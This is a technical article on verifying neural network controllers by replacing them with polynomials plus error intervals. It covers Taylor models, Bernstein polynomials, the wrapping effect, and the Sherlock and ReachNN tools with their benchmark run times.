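# Polynomial over-approximations of neural network controllers: Taylor models, Bernstein polynomials, and the trade between accuracy and run time

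## What it means to replace a neural network controller by a polynomial

A controller is the part of an engineered system that reads the system's state and sets its actuators, such as a spacecraft's thrusters or a car's steering. Engineers now often train neural networks to do this, by reinforcement learning or by imitating a slower controller, and these networks can perform very well in simulation. But each simulation covers only one starting state. To prove that a system stays safe from every starting state in some region, a verification tool has to compute with sets of states, and it is hard to compute the set of outputs that a network with hundreds of neurons produces from a set of inputs.

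One family of methods, most of it developed since 2019, replaces the network with a polynomial plus an interval that provably covers the difference between the two. Polynomials are convenient because their sums, products and compositions are also polynomials, and because established tools for enclosing the solutions of differential equations already compute with them. If the interval is wide, the computed set of states can overlap the unsafe region even though the real system never goes there. Narrowing the interval usually requires a higher-degree polynomial or a more careful way of finding one, and so takes more computing time.

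### The controlled system and the safety question

The physical system, or plant, is described by a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the vector of n state variables (positions, velocities, angles) and u is the vector of control inputs. The controller is a feed-forward network κ, a chain of layers that each multiply their input by a weight matrix, add a bias vector and apply a fixed activation function to every component of the result. Common activation functions are the ReLU, max(0, z); the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ); and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z).

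The plant runs continuously, but the network acts only at intervals. In the model from *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), the network reads the state at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on, where δ is the control step. At each reading it computes u = κ(x), and the plant runs with that u held constant until the next reading. The model also requires f to be Lipschitz continuous in x, which means that the change in f is at most a constant times the change in x. Each starting state x₀ then leads to exactly one trajectory, so the state at time t is a function φ(x₀, t) of only the starting state and the time. This function, called the flowmap, usually has no closed form.

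Real control loops contain more than a plant and a network. One example in *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. Its state consists of two positions, two velocities and a speed limit that falls as the craft nears its target. The network receives six numbers derived from these, and its two outputs pass through a tanh before they act as thrust. A proof has to cover the input scaling and the tanh as well as the network.

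The safety question is then whether any trajectory that starts in an initial set X₀ enters an unsafe set within K control steps. The reachable set contains every state the system can be in after starting in X₀, and the system is safe if this set does not intersect the unsafe set. No algorithm can compute reachable sets exactly in every case. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) derive this in *POLAR* from the fact that reachability is already undecidable for two-counter machines, a very simple kind of abstract computer, and network-controlled systems are more expressive. Iraky and Sogokon (2026) note in *TERA* that even without a network in the loop, exact computation works only for special classes of linear systems. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may also contain other states.

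### The standard loop

Nearly all the tools share one procedure.

1. Take the initial set X₀ as the current set.
2. Compute an enclosure U of the network's output, valid for every state in the current set.
3. Enclose the solutions of dx/dt = f(x, u) over one control step, with u held constant at any value that U allows. Tools usually cut the control step into shorter pieces and compute a flowpipe for each, that is, a set containing every state the system passes through during that piece.
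4. Evaluate the last flowpipe at the end of the control step, make the result the new current set, and return to the second item until K steps are done.

The union of the flowpipes contains every state that the system can reach in K steps. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves this for discrete-time systems by a one-line induction. Suppose that the computed set at step i contains all the states reachable at that step. Its image under the true map then contains all the states reachable at step i + 1, and the computed set at step i + 1 contains that image by construction.

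The proof requires only that the error bound be valid. The polynomial can come from a Taylor expansion, from samples or from a guess; if it fits poorly but its error interval is valid, the result is still correct, only larger than necessary. The choice of polynomial does affect whether a tool can prove a system safe. The tool returns one of two answers, which Xie and Alanwar write as PROVEN and UNKNOWN. PROVEN guarantees safety, while UNKNOWN does not settle whether the system is safe, because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe systems whose enclosures are too loose. With greater accuracy, a tool can therefore prove more of the safe systems safe.

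### Why a range for the control input is not enough

The simplest enclosure U is a range that gives a lower and an upper bound on the control input but doesn't record which state produces which value. Losing this information can make the bounds on the next state too wide. For example, let the next state be x + u, let the controller be u = −0.5x, and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The controller's output ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. If a tool keeps only this range, it must allow every combination of x and u, including x = 1 with u = 0.5, and it obtains [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. If it keeps u as a function of x, it can simplify x − 0.5x to 0.5x and obtain the exact range, [−0.5, 0.5].

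When only the controller's range is used, the computed set grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is about [−57.7, 57.7], while the true set has shrunk to roughly [−0.001, 0.001], so a stable system looks unstable. This happens because the controller pushes against the state and the range discards that relationship. Stabilising controllers generally work this way, so the loss affects the systems one would most like to verify.

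A function over-approximation preserves the relationship between the state and the network's output. It consists of a polynomial in the state and an error interval, and for each state, the polynomial's value plus the interval contains the network's output. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recounts that early tools combining output ranges with reachability analysis gave very loose results, which led researchers to approximate the network's function itself. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the loose results to ignoring the interaction between the controller and the plant.

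Range methods are still in use. They let a developer join two well-engineered tools, one for networks and one for differential equations, and the correctness of the combination follows from the correctness of each tool. They often do well on simple cases. Of the tools that Wang and colleagues compare, NNV, CORA, JuliaReach and RINO are range methods, while Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express compute function over-approximations. Some modern range methods use more than plain intervals. CORA works with polynomial zonotopes, which are sets formed as the image of a box under a polynomial map plus some independent error terms. The coordinates of such a set share variables, which preserves part of the dependence between the coordinates. Wang and colleagues still class CORA as a range method because those variables are not the initial states. In practice, the division between the two groups is less sharp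 than the toy example suggests.

### Taylor models and how to compute with them

The usual container for a function over-approximation is the Taylor model. It is a pair (p, I) of a polynomial p and an interval I, defined over a box D, and it encloses a function f if

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The interval I is the remainder, and its width measures the quality of the approximation. The idea is older than its use on neural networks. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) traces it to work by Lanford around 1980 and a detailed account by Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer in 1984. Berz and Makino popularised it under the name "Taylor models" from 1996.

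The name "Taylor model" is slightly misleading, because not every definition requires a Taylor expansion. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, do require one, with the derivatives of p matching those of f at the centre of D up to the chosen degree. Wang and colleagues allow any polynomial. Their wider definition is needed here because it allows p to be a Bernstein polynomial.

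The degree-3 Taylor polynomial of tanh at zero is x − x³/3. On [−0.5, 0.5] it differs from tanh by at most about 0.0038, with the largest difference at the endpoints, so (x − x³/3, [−0.0038, 0.0038]) is a Taylor model of tanh on that interval. On [−1, 1], an input set twice as wide, the same polynomial needs a remainder of about ±0.095, which is 25 times as large.

A higher degree can shrink the remainder but cannot remove it. Xie and Alanwar prove this for the sigmoid by showing that no finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities describes its graph over an interval, so no polynomial zonotope of any degree can match that graph exactly.

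Taylor models are useful because one can calculate with them. Suppose that (p, I) encloses f and (q, J) encloses g over the same box, and write B(p) for an interval that contains all values of p on the box. Addition is immediate: (p + q, I + J) encloses f + g. Multiplication takes more care, because the degree of p·q is the sum of the two degrees and would soon grow out of hand. The tool fixes a maximum degree k, moves all terms of higher degree into a separate polynomial r, and uses

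(p·q − r, I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r)).

The discarded terms thus survive only as an interval.

In numbers, let x range over [−1, 1] and let k = 2. Multiply (1 + x, [−0.01, 0.01]) by (2 + 0.1x², [−0.02, 0.02]). The product of the polynomials is 2 + 2x + 0.1x² + 0.1x³, so r = 0.1x³ and B(r) = [−0.1, 0.1]. The other contributions are:

- I·B(q) = [−0.01, 0.01]·[2, 2.1] = [−0.021, 0.021]
- B(p)·J = [0, 2]·[−0.02, 0.02] = [−0.04, 0.04]
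- I·J = [−0.0002, 0.0002]

The result is (2 + 2x + 0.1x², [−0.1612, 0.1612]). Well over half of the remainder comes from the one term that the truncation removed. With k = 3 the remainder would shrink to ±0.0612, but storing and computing with one more coefficient would add to the run time.

The bound B(p) also introduces error. On [0, 1] the polynomial x² − x ranges from −0.25 to 0, but bounding the two terms separately and subtracting gives [−1, 1], which is eight times as wide as the true range. Tighter bounds exist but take more computation.

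A Taylor model is carried through a neuron by composition. To apply a function g to a Taylor model (p, I), the tool first finds an interval that contains p + I. It then finds a Taylor model (q, J) of g on that interval, evaluates q at (p, I) with the rules for addition and multiplication, and adds J. Suppose the input of a tanh neuron is (0.5x, [−0.01, 0.01]) with x in [−1, 1]. The input lies in [−0.51, 0.51], where y − y³/3 approximates tanh(y) to within 0.0042. Substitution gives the polynomial x/2 − x³/24 with a remainder of ±0.0168. Of this, 0.01 comes from the input and 0.0042 from replacing tanh with the cubic. The remaining 0.0026 is overestimation, which arises because the arithmetic bounds the errors in y and y³/3 separately, although they partly cancel.

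Taylor models can also be integrated, and flowpipes depend on this. The tool starts with a rough polynomial for the solution of the differential equation, substitutes it into the right-hand side and integrates over time. Each repetition of this step, called Picard iteration, makes the terms in further powers of t correct. The tool then looks for a remainder interval that the same operation maps into itself, because such an interval provably contains the error. In POLAR, Huang and colleagues treat u as an extra state with derivative zero and use the Taylor model of the network's output as its starting value, so the plant equation includes the dependence of the control input on the state. All the polynomials have the coordinates of the initial state x₀ as variables, so a flowpipe encloses the reachable states and also records approximately which states each starting point leads to.

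### Bernstein polynomials

A Taylor expansion needs derivatives, and a ReLU has none at zero. Bernstein polynomials need only the values of the function on an evenly spaced grid. For a continuous function f on [a, b], write t = (x − a)/(b − a), so that t runs from 0 to 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree k is

B(x) = Σ f(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · tⁱ · (1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient "k choose i". The factors after f are the probabilities of i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of the sampled values, with most of the weight on samples near x. As k grows, B converges to f for every continuous f, though slowly.

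For the ReLU on [−1, 1] with k = 2, the samples at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, and the formula reduces to (x + 1)²/4. This curve lies on or above the ReLU throughout the interval, with a maximum gap of 0.25 at x = 0. So ((x + 1)²/4, [−0.25, 0]) is a valid Taylor model of the ReLU on this interval, even though the ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero.

A whole controller has several inputs. For a network κ on a box [l₁, u₁] × … × [l_n, u_n], choose a degree d_j for each input and rescale each coordinate to t_j = (x_j − l_j)/(u_j − l_j). The grid now has d_j + 1 points in direction j, and the polynomial is

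P(x) = Σ κ(grid point k₁, …, k_n) · Π C(d_j, k_j) · t_jᵏ · (1 − t_j)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over all grid points, the product runs over the n inputs, and the exponents k and d stand for k_j and d_j. If the current set of states is not a box, Huang and colleagues enclose it in one first, which is legitimate because a polynomial that is valid on a larger set is valid on the smaller one.

The formula does not give a remainder, so one has to be derived separately, typically from a Lipschitz constant of the network. This constant limits how much the network's output can change between sampled points.

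### The wrapping effect

Enclosing a set in a box after each step of a long computation makes the error grow. Moore's classical example, which *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) revisits, is the system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, which rotates every point about the origin at constant speed. A square of width 0.1 turns without growing, but after a turn of 45 degrees, the upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If each new box is then rotated and enclosed in the same way, the width grows by another factor of √2 at every step. After eight turns the square is back where it began, still 0.1 wide, while the box is 1.6 wide, or 16 times as wide. Shorter steps increase the growth over one revolution, which tends to a factor of e^(2π), about 535, as the angle per step tends to zero.

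A contracting system can appear to expand for the same reason. Revol, in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), gives the condition for repeatedly applying a map x → Ax + b. The iteration converges in ordinary arithmetic if the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, but it may still diverge in interval arithmetic if the spectral radius of |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, is above 1. For example, if A rotates the set by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 80 per cent of its size, the true set loses a fifth of its width at every step, while the box enclosing it widens by about 13 per cent.

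Berz claimed that Taylor models achieve a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect", but Neumaier called the claim unfounded. The polynomial part of a Taylor model avoids the effect because it can represent rotated and curved sets without a box. The remainder is still a box, so it is still subject to the effect. Neumaier granted that the effect is milder for strongly nonlinear systems at higher degrees. More than twenty years later, Iraky and Sogokon wrote that Taylor models mitigate the effect, and their tool adds a further technique for long time horizons.

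The toy controller shows how a small remainder can grow large, because the remainder is in effect a range over-approximation and has the same faults. Suppose that the tool encloses u in −0.5x + [−0.01, 0.01]. After one step the state is 0.5x₀ + [−0.01, 0.01], which is as tight as possible. In the second step the old remainder enters twice, once through x and once through u, and interval arithmetic adds the two contributions although they have opposite signs. The result is 0.25x₀ + [−0.025, 0.025], where ±0.015 would have been enough. Each further step multiplies the remainder by 1.5 and adds 0.01. After ten steps the remainder is about ±1.13, wider than the initial set, while the polynomial part has shrunk to 0.001x₀ and no longer matters.

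One remedy is a symbolic remainder, which stores the error interval together with the matrices that act on it, multiplies the matrices, and computes a box only once, at the end. Eight rotations by 45 degrees multiply to the identity, so the final box has the square's true width of 0.1. In the toy system, the remainder would always stay below ±0.02. This handles the linear part of each map, but the nonlinear terms still go through interval arithmetic.

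### Two ways to build the polynomial

The first option is to approximate the whole network, from input to output, as a single function. The tools Sherlock and ReachNN do this by evaluating the network at many points of the current set, constructing a polynomial from the values, and then bounding its error. This error enters only once, however many layers the network has, and ReachNN can handle any Lipschitz continuous network, including one with mixed activation functions. The weakness is the sampling, and Huang and colleagues judge in POLAR that the approach does not scale beyond systems with a few input dimensions.

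The alternative is to send a Taylor model through the network layer by layer, as Verisig 2.0 and POLAR do. For each layer the tool

- multiplies the incoming vector of Taylor models by the weight matrix and adds the biases, which introduces no error in the polynomial part;
- bounds the range of each neuron's input, and finds a polynomial and a remainder for the activation function on that range;
- composes the two, just as in the tanh example.

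In the layer-by-layer scheme, the hard approximation problem has only one variable, because an activation function takes a single number. The number of network inputs affects only the size of the polynomials that the tool carries. However, every layer adds to the remainder and enlarges the part inherited from earlier layers. If the remainder explodes, the method degrades to plain interval analysis, as the POLAR paper warns, and the extra work on polynomials is wasted. A tool that relies on Taylor expansions alone also cannot handle ReLU networks. Much of the later work is aimed at fixing these two defects while keeping the layer-by-layer scheme.

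### Where the time goes

A polynomial in n variables of total degree at most k has up to C(n + k, k) terms. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each variable has 4ⁿ coefficients, one for each grid point. For k = 3, the two counts are close when n is small, but the Bernstein count grows much faster as n increases.

| State variables n | Terms, total degree 3 | Terms, total degree 4 | Bernstein coefficients, degree 3 in each variable |
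|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 84 | 210 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 455 | 1,820 | 16,777,216 |

The last column counts full evaluations of the network, and the tool repeats the construction at every control step. A controller that acts ten times a second over a horizon of five seconds needs 50 constructions. With 12 inputs this is infeasible, even without the further work of bounding the error. By contrast, approximating a single neuron's activation function with a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 takes four samples, whatever the value of n.

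The layer-by-layer tools have a different burden because they store a polynomial in the initial state for every neuron. For a plant with six states and a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, they store 128 polynomials of up to 84 terms each at degree 3, or up to 10,752 coefficients. With 12 states, the total rises to 58,240, which is large but far below 16.8 million. Time is an additional variable during the flowpipe computation, so each polynomial for the six-state plant then has up to 120 terms.

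Neumaier estimates that storage grows in proportion to C(n + k, k), and work in proportion to that number times the number of arithmetic operations in the function. For multiplication, the work estimate seems too low, because C(2n + k, k) pairs of terms have a product of degree at most k. That is 455 pairs for n = 6 and k = 3, and 20,475 for n = 12 and k = 4. Both figures assume that every possible term is present. Sparse polynomials need less work, and many tools keep them sparse by moving very small terms into the remainder.

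Neumaier reports an early comparison of accuracy and run time between Makino's Taylor model code, COSY-VI, and an older program, AWA, which encloses sets in parallelepipeds. Makino tuned both programs for the task, which was to follow an asteroid around the Sun with guaranteed bounds. COSY-VI overestimated about 1,000 times less per revolution but took about 60 times as much processor time. AWA could complete only about three revolutions, so it could not produce longer forecasts despite being faster. The problem did not include a neural network, and the ratio may differ for problems that do.

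High-degree polynomials are also poorly suited to modern hardware. Graphics processors work best on fixed-size arrays, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) points out that the polynomials in classical Taylor models vary in length. The paper therefore keeps only a constant, a linear part and, optionally, terms that multiply a state variable by time, and moves everything else into the remainder. Storage then grows with n² instead of combinatorially.

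## Sherlock: local polynomials fitted to samples

Sherlock is the older of the two tools that approximate the whole network at once. It began as a tool for finding the smallest and largest output of a ReLU network over a set of inputs, to within a chosen tolerance (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*). *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) fits a polynomial to the network and uses Sherlock's optimisation to bound the error of the fit.

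Sherlock uses the standard control loop and relies on Flow*, a program that encloses the solutions of differential equations in Taylor models, for the plant. Sherlock encloses the network's output over a box D around the current set in three steps.

1. It evaluates the network at points sampled from D and fits a polynomial q to the values.
2. It computes an interval J that contains the gap between the network and q everywhere in D.
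3. It substitutes the Taylor model of the current set into q, adds J, and passes the result to Flow* as the control input.

### Fitting the polynomial

The fit needs no guarantee, because J covers any error the samples missed. Dutta and colleagues started from ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors at the sample points. This often gave large coefficients, which made the error bound harder to compute, so they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients (ridge regression). They also raised the degree one step at a time. They fitted a linear function first, then a purely quadratic one to the residuals, and stopped once the largest residual was within tolerance.

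Their worked example is TORA, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight has to bring to rest. It has four state variables and a controller with 300 neurons. On a box with sides of 0.1, the fit was

0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄

plus ten quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The proven error was 0.0178. The quadratic terms add up to only about 0.001 on this box, so the polynomial is nearly a plane. Its value varies by about 0.43 across the box, which means that a plain output range would have to be at least 0.4 wide. The remainder is 0.036 wide. About nine tenths of the variation in the control input therefore stays tied to the state, and only the last tenth enters the plant as unexplained uncertainty.

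### Bounding the gap

The hard part is computing J. The gap F(x) − q(x) between the network F and the polynomial is partly piecewise linear and partly polynomial, and maximising it directly is a mixed-integer nonlinear problem. According to Dutta and colleagues, solvers could not handle such problems even for tiny networks. Their way round this was to put a piecewise linear function f between the two and bound each side separately:

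|F(x) − q(x)| ≤ |F(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − q(x)|.

To build f, the tool picks a point in D that no piece covers yet and takes the tangent plane to q there. It puts a small box around the point and pushes the sides outward one at a time, as long as it can prove that the plane and q differ by at most ε on the box. It stores the box and the plane as one piece and repeats the process until the pieces cover D. If the difference exceeds ε even on the small starting box, the tool raises ε. The earlier pieces remain valid because they meet a stricter tolerance.

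The number of pieces depends on ε and on how strongly q curves. For q = x² on [−1, 1], the tangent at a point c differs from x² by (x − c)². With ε = 0.01, each piece can therefore extend 0.1 to either side of c, and the interval needs ten pieces. With ε = 0.0001, it needs 100. The number of pieces would grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the tool splits q into a sum of polynomials with few variables each, at most two if q is quadratic. It linearises each of these polynomials separately, with an equal share of the tolerance.

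That leaves the gap between f and the network, which are both piecewise linear. Here the tool uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which maximises a linear function under linear inequalities when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Let a be the weighted input of a ReLU neuron and z its output. With a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as |a| can get, the inequalities

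z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a + M·t, z ≤ M·(1 − t)

describe the neuron exactly. If t = 0 they force z = a, and if t = 1 they force z = 0. Each piece of f also gets a 0–1 variable. These variables must add up to 1, and the one that equals 1 confines x to its own box and fixes the value of f to its own plane. The solver finds the largest and smallest values of F − f, and widening that interval by ε on both sides gives J.

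Sherlock alternates between a fast local search and the MILP solver. As long as the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the local search can climb from one linear region to the next until it gets stuck at some value v. The solver then only has to check whether any point reaches v plus a small tolerance. If one does, the search resumes from there; otherwise, v plus the tolerance is a proven upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by no more than the tolerance. In *Sherlock*, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues timed both approaches on the original range problem. For a network of 3,057 neurons on a single core, the alternating search took 1 hour 7 minutes, and the solver alone took 15 hours.

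### Why small boxes help

Each part of this takes less computation on a small box. On a box where no neuron switches between active and inactive, the network is linear and a polynomial of degree 1 can match it exactly. Where neurons do switch, the polynomial has to smooth over the kinks, and a wide box usually contains more of them. The piecewise linear step also needs fewer pieces on a small box. For ε = 0.01, x² needs one piece on a box 0.2 wide, compared with ten on [−1, 1].

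However, q is valid only on the box for which the tool computed J, so the tool has to sample, fit and bound again at every control step.

Dutta and colleagues considered treating every linear region of the network as a separate mode of the system, which would be exact. They rejected this approach because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. It would also require cutting flowpipes along region boundaries, which loses precision. In their experiments, f never had more than 156 pieces in a control step.

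### The restriction to ReLU, and what drives the cost

The MILP encoding is exact for ReLU because the function consists of two straight pieces, but the sigmoid and tanh are curved. Dutta and colleagues note that their method extends to such functions by enclosing each curve between straight pieces, but every neuron then needs more 0–1 variables and adds its own error. In practice, Sherlock could effectively analyse only controllers with ReLU and linear functions, according to Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, the record of the first competition for tools of this kind.

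MILPs are NP-hard, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Each neuron adds a 0–1 variable, so run time often climbs steeply with network size, but size alone is a poor predictor. In the tool paper by Dutta and colleagues, the range computation took 0.9 seconds for a network of 200 neurons and almost six hours for one of 3,822, yet only three and a half minutes for one of 6,845. Run time also depends on the density of connections. In their 2017 paper, Dutta and colleagues tested random networks with eight layers of ten neurons. When 5 per cent of the weights were non-zero, Sherlock solved all 100 networks in an average of 0.01 seconds. At 95 per cent, it solved only 40 within the 20-minute limit.

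A higher degree would require more computation, because a more strongly curved polynomial needs more pieces and its terms can involve more variables at once. The 2019 experiments all used degree 2.

### The 2019 experiments

Dutta and colleagues tested eleven systems with 2 to 17 state variables on a laptop. The controllers had learned to imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Each system was subject to a small disturbance that varied over time. They usually aimed to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2. Run times are available for ten of the systems.

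| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons | Control steps | Largest error of the polynomial | Total time (s) | Share spent on the MILP | Share spent in Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 | 30 | 0.66 | 6.5 | 14% | 81% |
| 2 | 2 | 156 | 50 | 0.2 | 46.0 | 42% | 54% |
| 3 | 2 | 56 | 100 | 0.019 | 40.4 | 11% | 86% |
| 4 | 3 | 156 | 50 | 0.037 | 21.8 | 63% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 50 | 0.00007 | 19.5 | 45% | 51% |
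| 6 | 3 | 106 | 50 | 0.027 | 15.3 | 12% | 83% |
| 7 | 3 | 500 | 20 | 0.012 | 57.4 | 93% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 106 | 25 | 0.06 | 13.1 | 13% | 75% |
| 9 (TORA) | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.068 | 36.7 | 80% | 16% |
| 10 (car) | 4 | 500 | 50 | 0.02 | 1,081 | 1% | 98% |

Fitting the polynomial and making it piecewise linear never took more than 9 per cent of the time. The rest went to the MILP or to Flow*, depending on the network and the plant. For the smaller networks Flow* usually dominated, so a faster way of approximating the controller would have saved little time.

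The shape of the network greatly affected how long the MILP took. Benchmark 7 has 500 neurons in two layers, and bounding the error took about 2.7 seconds per control step. The car's controller also has 500 neurons, but in a single layer, and bounding the error took about 0.2 seconds per step even though it has two outputs. The number of linear pieces seems to have mattered less. Benchmark 8 had the most, 156, but spent only about 0.07 seconds per step on the MILP.

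The largest error, 0.66, occurs on benchmark 1, which also has the widest initial box, with sides of 0.4. Dutta and colleagues name two main limits of the method: large initial sets, which require either a higher degree or a larger remainder, and systems whose trajectories spread apart before they converge. Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes helps in such cases but takes a lot of computation for a large model.

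The system with 17 state variables is a quadrotor, which the tool followed for 10 time units from an initial box at most 0.01 wide. The network part is easier than one might expect with 17 variables, because the controller's output appears only in the equation for vertical velocity, and conventional feedback terms written into the plant model stabilise the rotation.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that Sherlock took 19.2 seconds on TORA and 329 seconds on the car in the 2019 competition. Sherlock also verified an adaptive cruise controller, using a polynomial of degree 1 with an error of 0.12. That run took under 4 seconds but covered only one metre of the lead car's 20-metre range of starting positions, so the full problem would need about twenty such runs. There was no result for a cart-pole controller that always pushes with a force of either 10 or −10. A polynomial is continuous,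 so on any box that contains the switch its remainder would have to be at least ±10, which is no better than bounding the force by the range from −10 to 10.

### Against plain output ranges

In the same paper, Dutta and colleagues also tested the simpler combination, in which Sherlock passes only an output range to Flow*. On TORA, starting from a box 0.01 wide, the error grew out of control after two steps. With polynomials, the analysis continued past 20 steps and stayed close to the simulated trajectories. The range version failed on all ten benchmarks in the table.

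This is strong evidence against passing bare intervals to the plant, at least without splitting the initial set, but it does not rule out every range method. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, record that CORA, using polynomial zonotopes, verified TORA from a box 0.1 wide in 9 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 66 seconds and had to split the initial set into 240 boxes.

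*Demo Abstract* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a gradient-based search, run after a failed proof, for an actual trajectory that violates the property. If the search finds one, the developer adds it to the training data, retrains the controller and verifies it again.

### What later tools changed

ReachNN appeared a few months later and kept Sherlock's outer loop, including Flow*. Huang and colleagues replaced the regression with a Bernstein polynomial and the MILP with an error bound computed from samples and a Lipschitz constant. This allowed activation functions other than ReLU, but on one ReLU benchmark ReachNN took 3,184 seconds and Sherlock took 41. The layer-by-layer tools, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, avoid the global optimisation problem. In the POLAR paper's own comparison, which included Sherlock, POLAR was on average eight times as fast as the next-fastest tool.

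Sherlock was not among the four tools in the 2026 competition, but the competition still used its TORA and car benchmarks, with the initial sets from 2019. One of the four tools, CROWN-Reach, has a similar structure to Sherlock. It bounds the network between linear functions of the state and combines these bounds with Flow*'s Taylor models, but it computes the bounds by propagating them through the layers instead of solving an MILP. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach took 2.9 seconds on TORA, with the initial set split into 12 parts.

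## ReachNN: one Bernstein polynomial for the whole network

ReachNN can handle any Lipschitz continuous network, while Sherlock is restricted to ReLU networks. Huang and colleagues designed ReachNN with controllers that mix activation functions in mind, such as those with ReLU in the hidden layers and tanh at the output to keep the control input within limits. Neither Sherlock nor the first version of Verisig, which rewrites sigmoid and tanh neurons as differential equations, could analyse such a network. However, ReachNN has to evaluate the network a very large number of times.

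### Building the polynomial

At each control step, ReachNN evaluates the network on a grid over a box around the current set and forms the multivariate Bernstein polynomial with degree d_j in variable j. It then uses the polynomial and its error interval as Sherlock does. For a controller with several outputs, Huang and colleagues suggest building one polynomial per output.

With two variables and degree 1 in each, the grid is the four corners of the box. Suppose the network's values there are 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0), 2 at (0, 1) and 3.2 at (1, 1). The polynomial is then t₁ + 2t₂ + 0.2t₁t₂, which matches all four values. At higher degrees it still matches the network at the corners but usually not at the other grid points, because it averages neighbouring values. Unlike Sherlock's regression, this construction involves no fitting, so only the degree has to be chosen. Huang and colleagues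 used degree 1 for all their ReLU controllers and degrees from 1 to 3 for the others.

### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Both of ReachNN's error bounds need a Lipschitz constant L of the network on the current box. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the spectral norm. The activation function can then stretch it by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Each layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of ‖W‖ or ‖W‖/4, and the product over all layers is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

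Huang and colleagues tighten this product by using the current box. They propagate intervals through the network to find the range of each neuron's input, then take the steepest slope on that range. If the input of a tanh neuron stays between 1 and 2, for example, the slope is at most 1 − tanh²(1), or about 0.42. In a ReLU layer, they drop the rows of W for neurons that are inactive on the whole box. For sigmoid and tanh layers, the formula applies the largest slope in the layer to all of its neurons, so a single tanh neuron whose input range includes zero brings the factor back to 1.

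The product is also pessimistic because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they multiply both coordinates by 0.3, but the product of the two norms is 9. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) describes this kind of bound as highly conservative and of limited practical use. It lists tighter replacements, including mixed-integer programs and LipSDP, a 2019 method based on semidefinite programming. All of these take more computation.

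### The a priori bound

The first error bound is available before the tool has evaluated anything except L. On a box with sides from l_j to u_j, the error is at most

ε = (L/2) · √(Σ 1/d_j) · max_j (u_j − l_j).

This error bound follows from the coin-tossing view of Bernstein polynomials. The polynomial's value at x is the network's average value at a random grid point, drawn with binomial weights centred on x. In rescaled coordinates, the variance of this point in direction j is t_j(1 − t_j)/d_j, which is at most 1/(4d_j). The average distance between the grid point and x is therefore at most ½√(Σ 1/d_j). Multiplying by the length of the input box's largest side gives a bound on the distance in the original units, and the network's output can change by at most L times that distance.

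For a network with two inputs and L = 5, on a box 0.1 wide, the bound at degree 3 in each variable is 2.5 · √(2/3) · 0.1, or about 0.20. At degree 1 it is 0.35, the same as the bound for replacing the network with its value at the centre of the box, since every point is within about 0.071 of the centre and 5 · 0.071 is also about 0.35. Halving the bound requires four times the degree. An error bound of 0.001 would require degree 125,000 in each variable and a grid of more than 15 billion points.

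The bound is much larger than the actual error for most functions, because it has to hold for the worst function with the given Lipschitz constant. For the ReLU on [−1, 1] at degree 2, the bound is 0.71 and the actual error is 0.25. Huang and colleagues regard the bound as a guide to the accuracy possible at a given degree, and use a second bound in practice.

### The sampled bound

For the second bound, ReachNN divides the box into p₁ × … × p_m cells, where m is the number of inputs, and compares the polynomial P with the network κ at the centre c of every cell. Between the centre and any other point of the cell, each of the two functions can change by at most L times half the cell's diagonal. The error on the whole box is therefore at most

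ε = max |P(c) − κ(c)| + L · √(Σ ((u_j − l_j)/p_j)²),

where the maximum runs over all the centres. The second term is an allowance for what might happen between the samples. The user chooses an upper limit δ for it, and the tool sets

p_j = ⌈L(u_j − l_j)√m / δ⌉.

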